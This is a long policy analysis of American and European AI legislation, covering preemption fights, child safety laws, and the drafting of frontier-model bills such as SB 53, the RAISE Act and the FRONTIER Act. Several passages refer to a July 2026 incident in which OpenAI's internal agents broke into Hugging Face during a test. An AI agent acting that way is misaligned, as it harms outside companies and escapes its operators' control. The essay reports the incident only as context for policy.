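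Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes the Justice Department's companion task force as the department's main link to Clayton's group. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the task force targets foreign state actors, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse advanced AI. One of its leaders also wants to press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave. This second aim is the one relevant to the July breach, in which OpenAI's own agents, not criminals misusing them, broke into another company during a test.

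## Do child safety and job protection demands help or displace frontier rules?

Messages about jobs and children did best in the Seismic Foundation's test, and both causes matter even if no frontier model ever escapes from a laboratory. Some safety advocates hope that people who join over these causes will later support rules for frontier models. So far these campaigns have done much more to stop Congress from overriding state laws than to win new frontier rules.

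### The fight over a federal moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, without replacing those laws. Preemption, a federal override of state law, is usually much narrower. In 1978, Congress stopped states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services", but states could still license pilots and hold airlines liable for damaged luggage.

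Supporters of the moratorium on state AI regulation said a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back in competing with China. Senate rules limit what a budget bill may contain, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal money. The Star's *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025) reports that he first wanted to bar states that regulate AI from a $42 billion broadband fund. A later version would have barred them only from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

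The moratorium's opponents had little else in common. Child safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and social media, and musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of a performer's voice. A dockworkers' union wanted states to be able to protect workers from automation. A majority of Republican governors defended their own powers. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republican, asked Congress to drop the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films.

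Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to Congress. One was Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She warned that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

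On Sunday, June 29, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had led the criticism in the Senate. It cut the moratorium to five years and conditionally exempted state laws on child safety and performers' rights. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later, saying the text could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on Tuesday, July 1.

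The moratorium was closer to surviving than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and the only vote against removal came from Thom Tillis, who opposed the wider budget bill. Cruz said that his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He had an obvious motive for saying so, but Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and was on the winning side, also thought that the moratorium might have survived only hours earlier. The broad coalition made it hard for Blackburn to stay in the deal, and her withdrawal probably decided the outcome.

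### What the compromise would have done to frontier laws

The compromise exempted laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the right to control one's own name and likeness, but not frontier safety laws. The only other exemption was for "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that don't single out AI. LawAI thinks a court would probably not count California's SB 53 as generally applicable, because it imposes requirements specifically on AI companies. The same reasoning would apply to the New York and Illinois laws.

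The moratorium thus threatened all three frontier laws before any governor had signed them. eWeek's *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Might Only Prevent State AI Laws* reports that the five-year ban would have applied to any state that claimed part of the $500 million. Such a state could not have enforced a frontier law until about 2030. California might well have refused the money, which averages only $10 million per state. A smaller state with no frontier law yet would have had less reason to refuse the money and less reason to write such a law.

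Even the child safety exemption might have failed, because it protected a law only if the law put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) point out in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They conclude that the laws Blackburn wanted to save would most likely have lost their protection, and that companies could probably have sued states directly.

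R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which supported the moratorium, gives the opposite reading and predicts that states would stretch the exemption to cover many laws that regulate AI under another name. No court ever had to choose between these readings. But legislators usually write chatbot laws because of something chatbots do, so it is hard to see how these laws could avoid burdening AI more than other products.

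This drafting weakness may have saved the frontier laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects statements against the deal, including one from a coalition of more than 130 organizations. Most of the child safety groups' complaints are about the burden test's effect on laws protecting children. None of the statements mentions compute thresholds, model evaluations or loss of control. If Cruz had removed the test, these groups would have lost their main objection, and frontier laws would still have been frozen.

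Some of the coalition would have stayed, because the dockworkers, the writers' union and the state legislatures' association opposed any moratorium, and Blackburn said that Congress should first pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and a privacy law. But polling suggests that a clean exemption would have been popular. In a May 2025 survey for Common Sense Media, which Public Citizen includes in its memo, nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI rules, while 81% said that Congress should not stop states from protecting children's safety and privacy online.

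### The exemption in later proposals

Republicans tried again to pass preemption in November 2025 by adding it to the annual defense bill, but failed. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order, which can't override state laws by itself but told officials to draft a law that would. Section 8(b) of the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), says the draft must not propose preempting state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the state's own use of AI.

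Voters were angriest about children and data centers. The order took the opposite approach to the duties at the center of frontier laws, directing the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. SB 53 consists largely of reporting and disclosure requirements.

The child safety exemption in the order was also narrower than it looked, because it limited only what officials could recommend to Congress. It did not apply to the sections that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states whose laws it found onerous.

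The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, opens with a section on protecting children. It would let states enforce "generally applicable" laws that protect children and would leave data center zoning to them. But it would bar states from regulating AI development, and it opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI. On frontier models, it recommends only that national security agencies understand what the models can do and plan for the risks.

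Steptoe, a law firm, reads the framework as sparing child safety laws. That may be too generous, because under LawAI's reading, a law written specifically for chatbots would not be "generally applicable". The White House's own example is a ban on child sexual abuse material, which applies regardless of how the material is made.

### Is child safety splitting the coalition?

*A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, suggests two reasons the White House may have put the section on children first. It may have been acknowledging an issue that both parties care about, or it may have been trying to "soften" preemption by leading with popular proposals. In Schattschneider's terms, exempting child safety laws from preemption narrows the scope of the conflict. Child safety groups brought many people into the fight in 2025,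 and they have less reason to join the next one if nobody is threatening their laws.

In June 2026 the offer became more explicit. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with AI copies of people. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reports that White House offices met child safety groups that week, and that Blackburn was leading the Senate talks. Blackburn's withdrawal had ended the 2025 moratorium, and she was now discussing preemption in return for the laws she had asked for then.

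Blackburn's office described the preemption as limited to the subjects that the federal package covered. If that limit held, a package about children and deepfakes would not have preempted SB 53. The risk was that negotiators would add a thin section on frontier models and thereby preempt the strong state rules on the same subject.

The line the White House drew also has a principled defense. States have traditionally protected the health and safety of their residents, while frontier models cross state lines and affect national security. LawAI opposed the moratorium but thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who wrote his state's frontier bill and opposes broad preemption, takes a similar view. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he would leave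 child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and catastrophic risks to Washington.

An exemption for children therefore doesn't prove a plan to divide anyone. The better test is what Congress would enact in place of the frontier laws it removes. The 2025 moratorium offered no replacement, and the March framework offered very little. The House's Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, proposed a federal framework but would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

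By September the offer was better. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The July breach of Hugging Face must explain part of this change, but the moratorium's defeat was also necessary, because companies that already had a national override would have had little reason to accept federal powers in exchange for one.

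The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar new state requirements for frontier audits and incident reporting but keep the exemption for state rules that protect minors.

### What the campaigns won

The child safety and job campaigns also won their own laws, but few of these affect how a company trains or tests a frontier model.

| Measure | What it requires | Effect on frontier training or testing |
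|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 (signed October 2025) | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, a protocol for suicidal users, break reminders for minors | No direct duty |
| OpenAI and Common Sense Media's California ballot proposal (January 2026) | Age checks, parental controls, limits on advertising to children, independent child safety audits | Outside audits, but only of risks to children |
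| KOSA (through Senate committee, August 2026) | Reasonable measures against harms such as suicide and sexual exploitation of users under 17; strictest settings by default | None |
| CHATBOT Act (through Senate committee, August 2026) | Family accounts, parental consent for teenagers, reasonable efforts against obscene content and help with suicide | Companies would need to test answers to minors |
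| Youth AI Privacy Act (through Senate committee, August 2026) | No advertising to minors in chatbots, a default 30-day limit on keeping their data | Limits on training with minors' data |
| California's law on automated firing (September 2026) | No firing decisions by AI alone | None; it binds employers |

These laws are reasonably precise about the harms they address, and parents who campaigned for them got something close to what they asked for. SB 243 specifies what companies must disclose, to whom and how often (every three hours for minors in a long conversation), and it lets injured users sue. New York's law on AI companions requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

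In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill, backed by Common Sense Media, that would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He objected that it was too broad. Common Sense Media then prepared a ballot measure, OpenAI proposed a rival one, and in January 2026 they merged the two. In the merged measure, OpenAI accepted an independent audit, which frontier safety advocates also want. But an auditor who checks whether a chatbot grooms children has no reason to check whether the underlying model can help with a cyberattack, or to look at models the company hasn't released.

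The Youth AI Privacy Act comes closest to restricting how models are trained. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026) reports that privacy groups welcomed the Act's limits on the use of minors' data, including for model training. Such a rule could make a developer change its training data, but it wouldn't limit the capability of the finished model.

As introduced, the bill told the Federal Trade Commission to decide how long a chatbot could use a minor's data. The committee also removed that power and wrote a 30-day limit into the text. This fits Lavertu's finding that Congress delegates less on subjects the public cares about. A retention period fixed in statute may last well enough, but a compute threshold set the same way would become outdated.

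The CHATBOT Act has the most useful indirect effect. To make reasonable efforts to stop a chatbot helping with suicide, a company has to test what the chatbot does in such conversations, and it may have to retrain the model if the results are bad. The staff and methods for that work could also serve other evaluations. But the duty depends on who uses the product. The bill could cover a start-up that builds a companion on somebody else's model, but it would not cover the internal agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were not talking to children.

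Demands for job protection have produced less. California's firing law applies to the employer who uses the software, not the company that trained the model. Its practical value will depend on how much human review is enough to comply, since a manager who approves a list of names without reading it has technically made a decision. An older Colorado law went further by requiring safeguards against discrimination when AI makes important decisions, including about employment. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a version based mostly on notices, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center said removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

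### Did support move between the causes?

The best evidence of displacement is the Senate Commerce Committee's meeting on August 5, 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists KOSA, the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill on AI toys among the measures it approved by voice vote. KOSA had 75 Senate cosponsors. Cruz had been negotiating a wider package that paired AI guardrails with preemption, but he postponed it until after the summer recess, according to *Five Kids Safety Bills Hit the Senate Markup Table August 5* by Conservative Ladies of America.

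KOSA was much further along, having passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024, and the package stalled because the negotiators couldn't agree on it. The children's bills therefore don't fully explain why the frontier rules were left behind. Separating the two may even have protected state frontier laws, because the June trade became less attractive once child safety groups saw their bills advance without having to accept preemption.

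Frontier AI groups have backed child safety legislation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists among the bill's backers Encode AI, a youth group that supports frontier laws, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had opposed the 2025 compromise. There is less evidence of child safety groups backing frontier rules. Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill is the most promising case, because it combines protections for children with a duty of care on AI developers. It would also preempt state laws only where they conflict with it.

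The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, also backs the CHATBOT Act. In its position on preemption, it lists both child safety and transparency among the protections that a federal framework should distinguish from "ideological mandates". Conservatives who accept that distinction could support keeping frontier disclosure rules too.

Of the cases here, only Utah had a single bill that joined child protection with frontier safety. Fiefia's HB 286 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California. It would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan, and a child protection plan if their chatbots had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably reach them. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to one state office within 15 days. This combination is sensible because both parts rely on the same companies, reports and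 officials, and neither has to become vaguer to accommodate the other.

A House committee approved the bill without dissent. Then, on February 12, 2026, a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate. Although the same administration was promising not to preempt state child safety laws, including a child protection plan did not save the bill's frontier provisions. The plan may have helped with Fiefia's colleagues, but nobody can tell how they would have voted on the frontier provisions alone.

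Labor may be a steadier ally against preemption than the child safety movement, because nobody has offered labor an exemption. The March framework proposes to help workers by "non-regulatory methods" such as training, although in an Ipsos poll that month almost three quarters of Americans wanted the government to act to prevent job losses from AI. The framework also proposes that states not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. Most American employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, so companies could argue that this provision covers California's firing law. Unions and frontier safety advocates could therefore both lose state laws to preemption. Opposing it is their only shared interest for now, because the firing law requires nothing of the companies that train frontier models.

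After the November elections, preemption can't pass the next Congress without Democratic votes. Child safety groups, unions and frontier advocates all have allies in the new majorities. Fiefia, who beat an incumbent 69.5% to 30.5% in the Republican primary, won a state Senate seat and plans to bring his bill back in 2027.

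## Do technical rules keep their substance when few people are watching?

Technical rules often lose substance when few people are watching. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union weakened or postponed technical AI rules without any popular movement asking them to. The definitions mostly survived, and some became clearer, but the rules lost outside checks, penalties and their original starting dates, the provisions that cost companies the most.

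Critics can blame mass politics for lost precision only if technical rules stay more precise when officials, experts and lobbyists write them with little public attention, so those cases are the right comparison. Pollsters rarely ask about individual bills, so any ranking of bills by public attention is a rough judgment.

### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Early versions would have created a state regulator for frontier models and required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They would also have let the attorney general seek penalties for poor precautions before anyone was hurt.

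Anthropic asked for several cuts in a letter that July. In August legislators dropped the regulator and the perjury penalty, and limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". The new duty was weaker but more precise, because courts have applied reasonable care for generations, whereas nobody knew what would count as reasonable assurance from an AI company.

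The amended bill still required a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. OpenAI, Google, Meta and prominent investors opposed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, writing that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security".

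Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of the criticism of them. But exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold, so he evidently found it acceptable once less depended on it.

SB 1047 got a lot of attention for a state technology bill, including open letters from scientists and actors. But few voters would have recognized its number, and no politician expected to lose an election over it. Companies and investors, meanwhile, followed it closely.

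SB 53 passed with less conflict than SB 1047 and drew more on expert advice. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed that bill. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Legislators wrote transparency and whistleblower provisions into SB 53, along with yearly audits from 2030, but removed the audits in September 2025, weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Technology companies had fought similar audits elsewhere as too burdensome.

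The experts' advice did not protect the provision that would have let outsiders verify the rest, which is roughly what Culpepper's account of low-salience politics would predict.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large margins in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier draft had also required outside audits. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, cut both maximum fines by 90% and brought most of the bill's duties close to California's.

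Hochul had a fair point about specificity, since the bill contained no test for an unreasonable risk. She could have asked for one, but the final law dropped the ban instead. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, so she did not accept everything industry wanted.

Leading the Future, the industry-backed political network, had announced in November that it would spend money against the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. This made the bill better known, but mainly to people who already followed AI policy. Hochul faced organized companies on one side and a fairly small group of safety advocates on the other.

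Illinois's SB 315 includes audits, so quiet lawmaking does not always strip them out. Legislators had passed the bill by early June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and months before the midterms. AI was already a political issue by then, mostly because of data centers, but no mass campaign had formed around auditors. Legislators may have felt freer to be strict because voters were generally hostile to AI companies. Illinois may also have had less to lose because it has few frontier developers.

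The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, which gives companies time to seek a repeal or a federal override. California legislators have worked on rules for auditors. AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and follow rules on independence. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced the same year, would let the state approve private bodies that certify AI models.

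The original SB 813 also gave developers of certified models a defense in lawsuits over injury or damage. This is another way a technical rule can lose substance, because a company may value a certificate more as legal protection than as a safety check, and would then look for the least demanding certifier. To counter this, the bill let the state withdraw its approval of a certifier, for example if its methods had become obsolete. The scheme depends on this clause, though few voters will ever hear of it.

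### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27 and postponed them to December 2, 2027. The law also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028.

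In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. They had a real technical argument, because the standards that would tell companies how to comply were behind schedule, and enforcing a duty before it is spelled out is hard on smaller firms. Civil society groups objected, but the timetable never became an election issue anywhere.

The amending law also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from December 2, 2026. The ban followed a scandal over sexualized images of real people made with xAI's Grok chatbot. European legislators rushed through this prohibition, which had public attention, and in the same law gave companies an extra 12 to 16 months to meet duties that most people had not noticed. The frontier model rules, with their 10^25 threshold, kept their dates.

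| Rule | What it lost | Who wanted the change | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Its regulator, perjury penalty and most penalties before harm, then everything to the veto | Anthropic sought several cuts; OpenAI, Google, Meta and investors opposed the bill | High in the technology press, low among voters |
| SB 53 (2025) | Yearly audits from 2030 | Technology companies had fought such audits elsewhere | Low |
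| RAISE Act (2025) | The ban on risky releases, 90% of the maximum fines, and earlier the audits | Governor Hochul, after industry lobbying | Low, rising late |
| EU high-risk duties (2026) | 12 to 16 months | Companies, citing missing standards | Low |

If these rules failed, they did so by losing substance. None became a blunt measure like a national halt to construction. But the table may overstate the loss, because it compares each law with what its sponsors first sought, and sponsors often ask for more than they expect to get. Some of what was dropped was also poorly drafted.

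### The FRONTIER Act from June to July

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, allows a better test because the same two representatives rewrote the same proposal while public attention grew. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has far more technical training than most legislators. He is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence. His coauthor is Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

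The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on June 4, 2026, was 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and its frontier rules applied to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies would have had to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months, and could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. These checks were stronger than any state's. In exchange, the draft would have frozen state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

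The drafters borrowed heavily from the states whose AI laws they wanted to freeze. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* dates the draft to just after the Illinois bill passed, and IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the draft's licensed audits as an expansion of the Illinois idea. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the freeze could override the California, New York and Illinois laws.

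The draft quickly drew support from two software and technology trade groups and opposition from Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main US labor federation, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote on June 16 to oppose the freeze. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that wants frontier rules, told MeriTalk that tying states' hands "would be a generational mistake" (*House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

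The revised bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 improved on the draft in several technical respects. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, notes that the deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours. It also counts four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require no harm, so the definition is broader than California's or Illinois's. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the July breach of Hugging Face would probably be reportable as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that phrase.

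The bill also addresses a weakness in the Illinois audits, which is that a company with a thin framework can pass them. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a licensed reviewer to judge whether their frameworks are adequate. The reviewer would report at least every six months and could lose its license if the models it verified turned out to be badly protected. Smaller frontier companies would need only a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois, so fewer companies would face licensed reviews than under the June draft.

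The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No state law grants this power. An emergency order would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, which would close the distillation gap, at least in emergencies.

ARI titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Public Knowledge had opposed the draft but now backs the bill. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the sponsors took the group's feedback and narrowed the override of state law to catastrophic risks, leaving child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. Her office has an interest in giving that account, but the text did change where the critics had asked.

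### What the experts got wrong

Specialists wrote the July bill with few voters looking on, and it still contains some strikingly loose provisions.

The bill's central standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The reviewer would have to decide whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The bill provides no number or method for this, so the standard is almost as vague as "until proven safe". A company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a fairly large chance of disaster, and two honest reviewers could reach opposite answers.

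The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, could raise the bill's 10^26 compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. Yet the bill also tells the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. If those advances continue, it might make sense to lower the threshold, but that would take an act of Congress. The bill also refers several times to a "subsection (l)" that holds the threshold, but its definitions are numbered from 1 to 22 and no such subsection exists. A court would surely read this as the twelfth definition, since "l" is the twelfth letter, but the slip shows that expert drafting can be careless too.

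The July version of the override is narrower than June's broad, temporary freeze, but it has no end date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, though the word "new" might seem to protect laws already in force.

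The override of state laws would also take effect immediately, while developers would get a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. In a statement republished by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI auditing, praised the bill but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Without that change, companies could have weaker duties for a year or more after the stronger federal law passes.

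The emergency power is also narrower than it sounds, because the bill keeps California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The July breach would have been reportable, but the Secretary could have stopped the agents only by finding that the next incident might reach that threshold. The section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

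### The November revision

By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays Politico's report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than its own, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors with few people involved. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she released a summary on November 19 but not the full text, so the clause that most needs checking isn't available yet.

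| Provision | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Freezes laws on model development for three years | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date | Overrides only weaker state laws |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Covers more incidents |
| Outside review | Licensed auditors every six months for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Yearly audits for large developers; licensed reviews at least every six months for the largest | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |

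The change to state laws is the most valuable of the three. If the federal standard is a floor, Congress can set a mediocre one without lowering better state standards, and states can respond to new problems. Illinois could keep its audits, and California could restore the audits it removed.

If federal rules are only a floor and every state may add to them, a developer could face several definitions of an incident and several deadlines for the same event. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told the December panel reported by Keith that the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, which would leave states less reason to add their own. A strong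 federal law could satisfy both, although CCIA fought Connecticut's broad AI law this year and would probably not like Butler's version.

### How much credit does the public deserve?

Public pressure explains some of the revision, but less than the sequence of events suggests.

The changes between June and July came mostly from organized critics. Public Knowledge, the unions and the state lawmakers all objected to the freeze within weeks. The Hugging Face breach came too late to explain the new deadline or the narrower override. News that OpenAI's agents were responsible broke in the same week as the bill, whose text is time-stamped July 22. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, did cite the breach in the launch statement that Rep. Lori Trahan's office released. An incident like that makes a finished bill easier to defend, and the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican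 has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) used it to argue that Congress should pass a bill in a "not-watered-down form".

Ordinary pressure-group politics therefore improved the bill when few voters could have named it. This is some evidence that a technical rule can keep its substance without a mass audience. However, unions and state legislators brought more people into the fight than specialists could have, and their main complaint was about states' rights to regulate, not the design of audits.

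In November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan had put her name to a broad freeze in June, when nothing could pass the House without Republican support, but she dropped it with a Democratic House coming in January. The simplest explanation is that she no longer needed Obernolte's agreement on state laws, and perhaps always preferred a floor.

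Voters gave Trahan that majority, and more than half told NBC's exit poll that the issue was a crucial or major factor in their choice. But they cared more about the economy, and a Democratic landslide driven by fuel prices would have freed her just as well. Nobody can separate the two effects using one election. Public anger at data centers is also no guide to which state audit laws a federal bill should override.

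The July incidents explain the wider reporting duties better than a popular movement does. News coverage of an accident also draws public attention, but the breach made a technical question concrete without reducing it to a slogan. Legislators from both parties spent the autumn responding to the incidents, and Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, according to Crowell & Moring, would require developers to promptly report lost control of autonomous agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe recursive self-improvement.

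Companies had already accepted much of the bill. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and third-party audits. Six of the largest firms had also promised in the White House accord to use outside auditors. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft in which Anthropic would accept incident reporting and outside evaluators, who would have to alert the Commerce Department to an imminent danger within 72 hours. But the draft would let the government block a model only by persuading a federal judge, and it would override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents.

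Company support can explain why audits survived, but not why the floor did, since the floor leaves in place the state rules that industry most wants gone. CCIA estimates that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The Democrats' new majority probably secured the floor, which expert agreement had failed to do.

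The audits of recursive self-improvement are the provision most likely to owe something to popular politics. Sanders and Casar want to ban AI that builds more advanced AI. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan also wants a ban, and Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a bill that would prohibit such models until federal guardrails are in place, according to Crowell & Moring. Trahan would instead require disclosure and audits. Popular pressure for a ban may have led her to take up the subject, with specialists supplying the rule. She may also have taken the idea from researchers, who have worried about it for decades.

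None of this is law. The July bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, and Trahan's rewrite may lose some of the Republicans. In the next Senate, Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they need to end debate on most bills, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. His administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, so Republicans are most likely to ask for concessions on the floor clause in exchange for their votes.

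## What happened when other technical subjects became popular causes?

No frontier AI law has been in force long enough to measure its effects. But Congress has regulated other technical subjects in response to public demands, and some of those laws are old enough to judge. They include a ban on cancer-causing food additives, a limit on car exhaust, a ban on certain guns and a ban on risky trading by banks. Four famous laws can't establish a general pattern, and the public pressure behind them ranged from modest to enormous, but they are useful because they held up or failed for different reasons.

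### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress barred any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose. The ban, named after New York congressman James Delaney, is almost as simple as a slogan. Many people feared cancer, but no protests like those of Earth Day in 1970 preceded the ban, so Congress was probably under only modest pressure to pass it.

Most of the trouble came from pesticides. A pesticide residue counted as an additive only if processing concentrated it, as when ketchup contained more of it than the raw tomatoes did. According to the Environmental Working Group's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, the clause covered perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides. For raw food, the Environmental Protection Agency could weigh health against the need for an adequate and economical food supply (Mintzer and Osteen 1997, *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in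 Food*). The same chemical could therefore be legal on raw tomatoes but illegal in ketchup.

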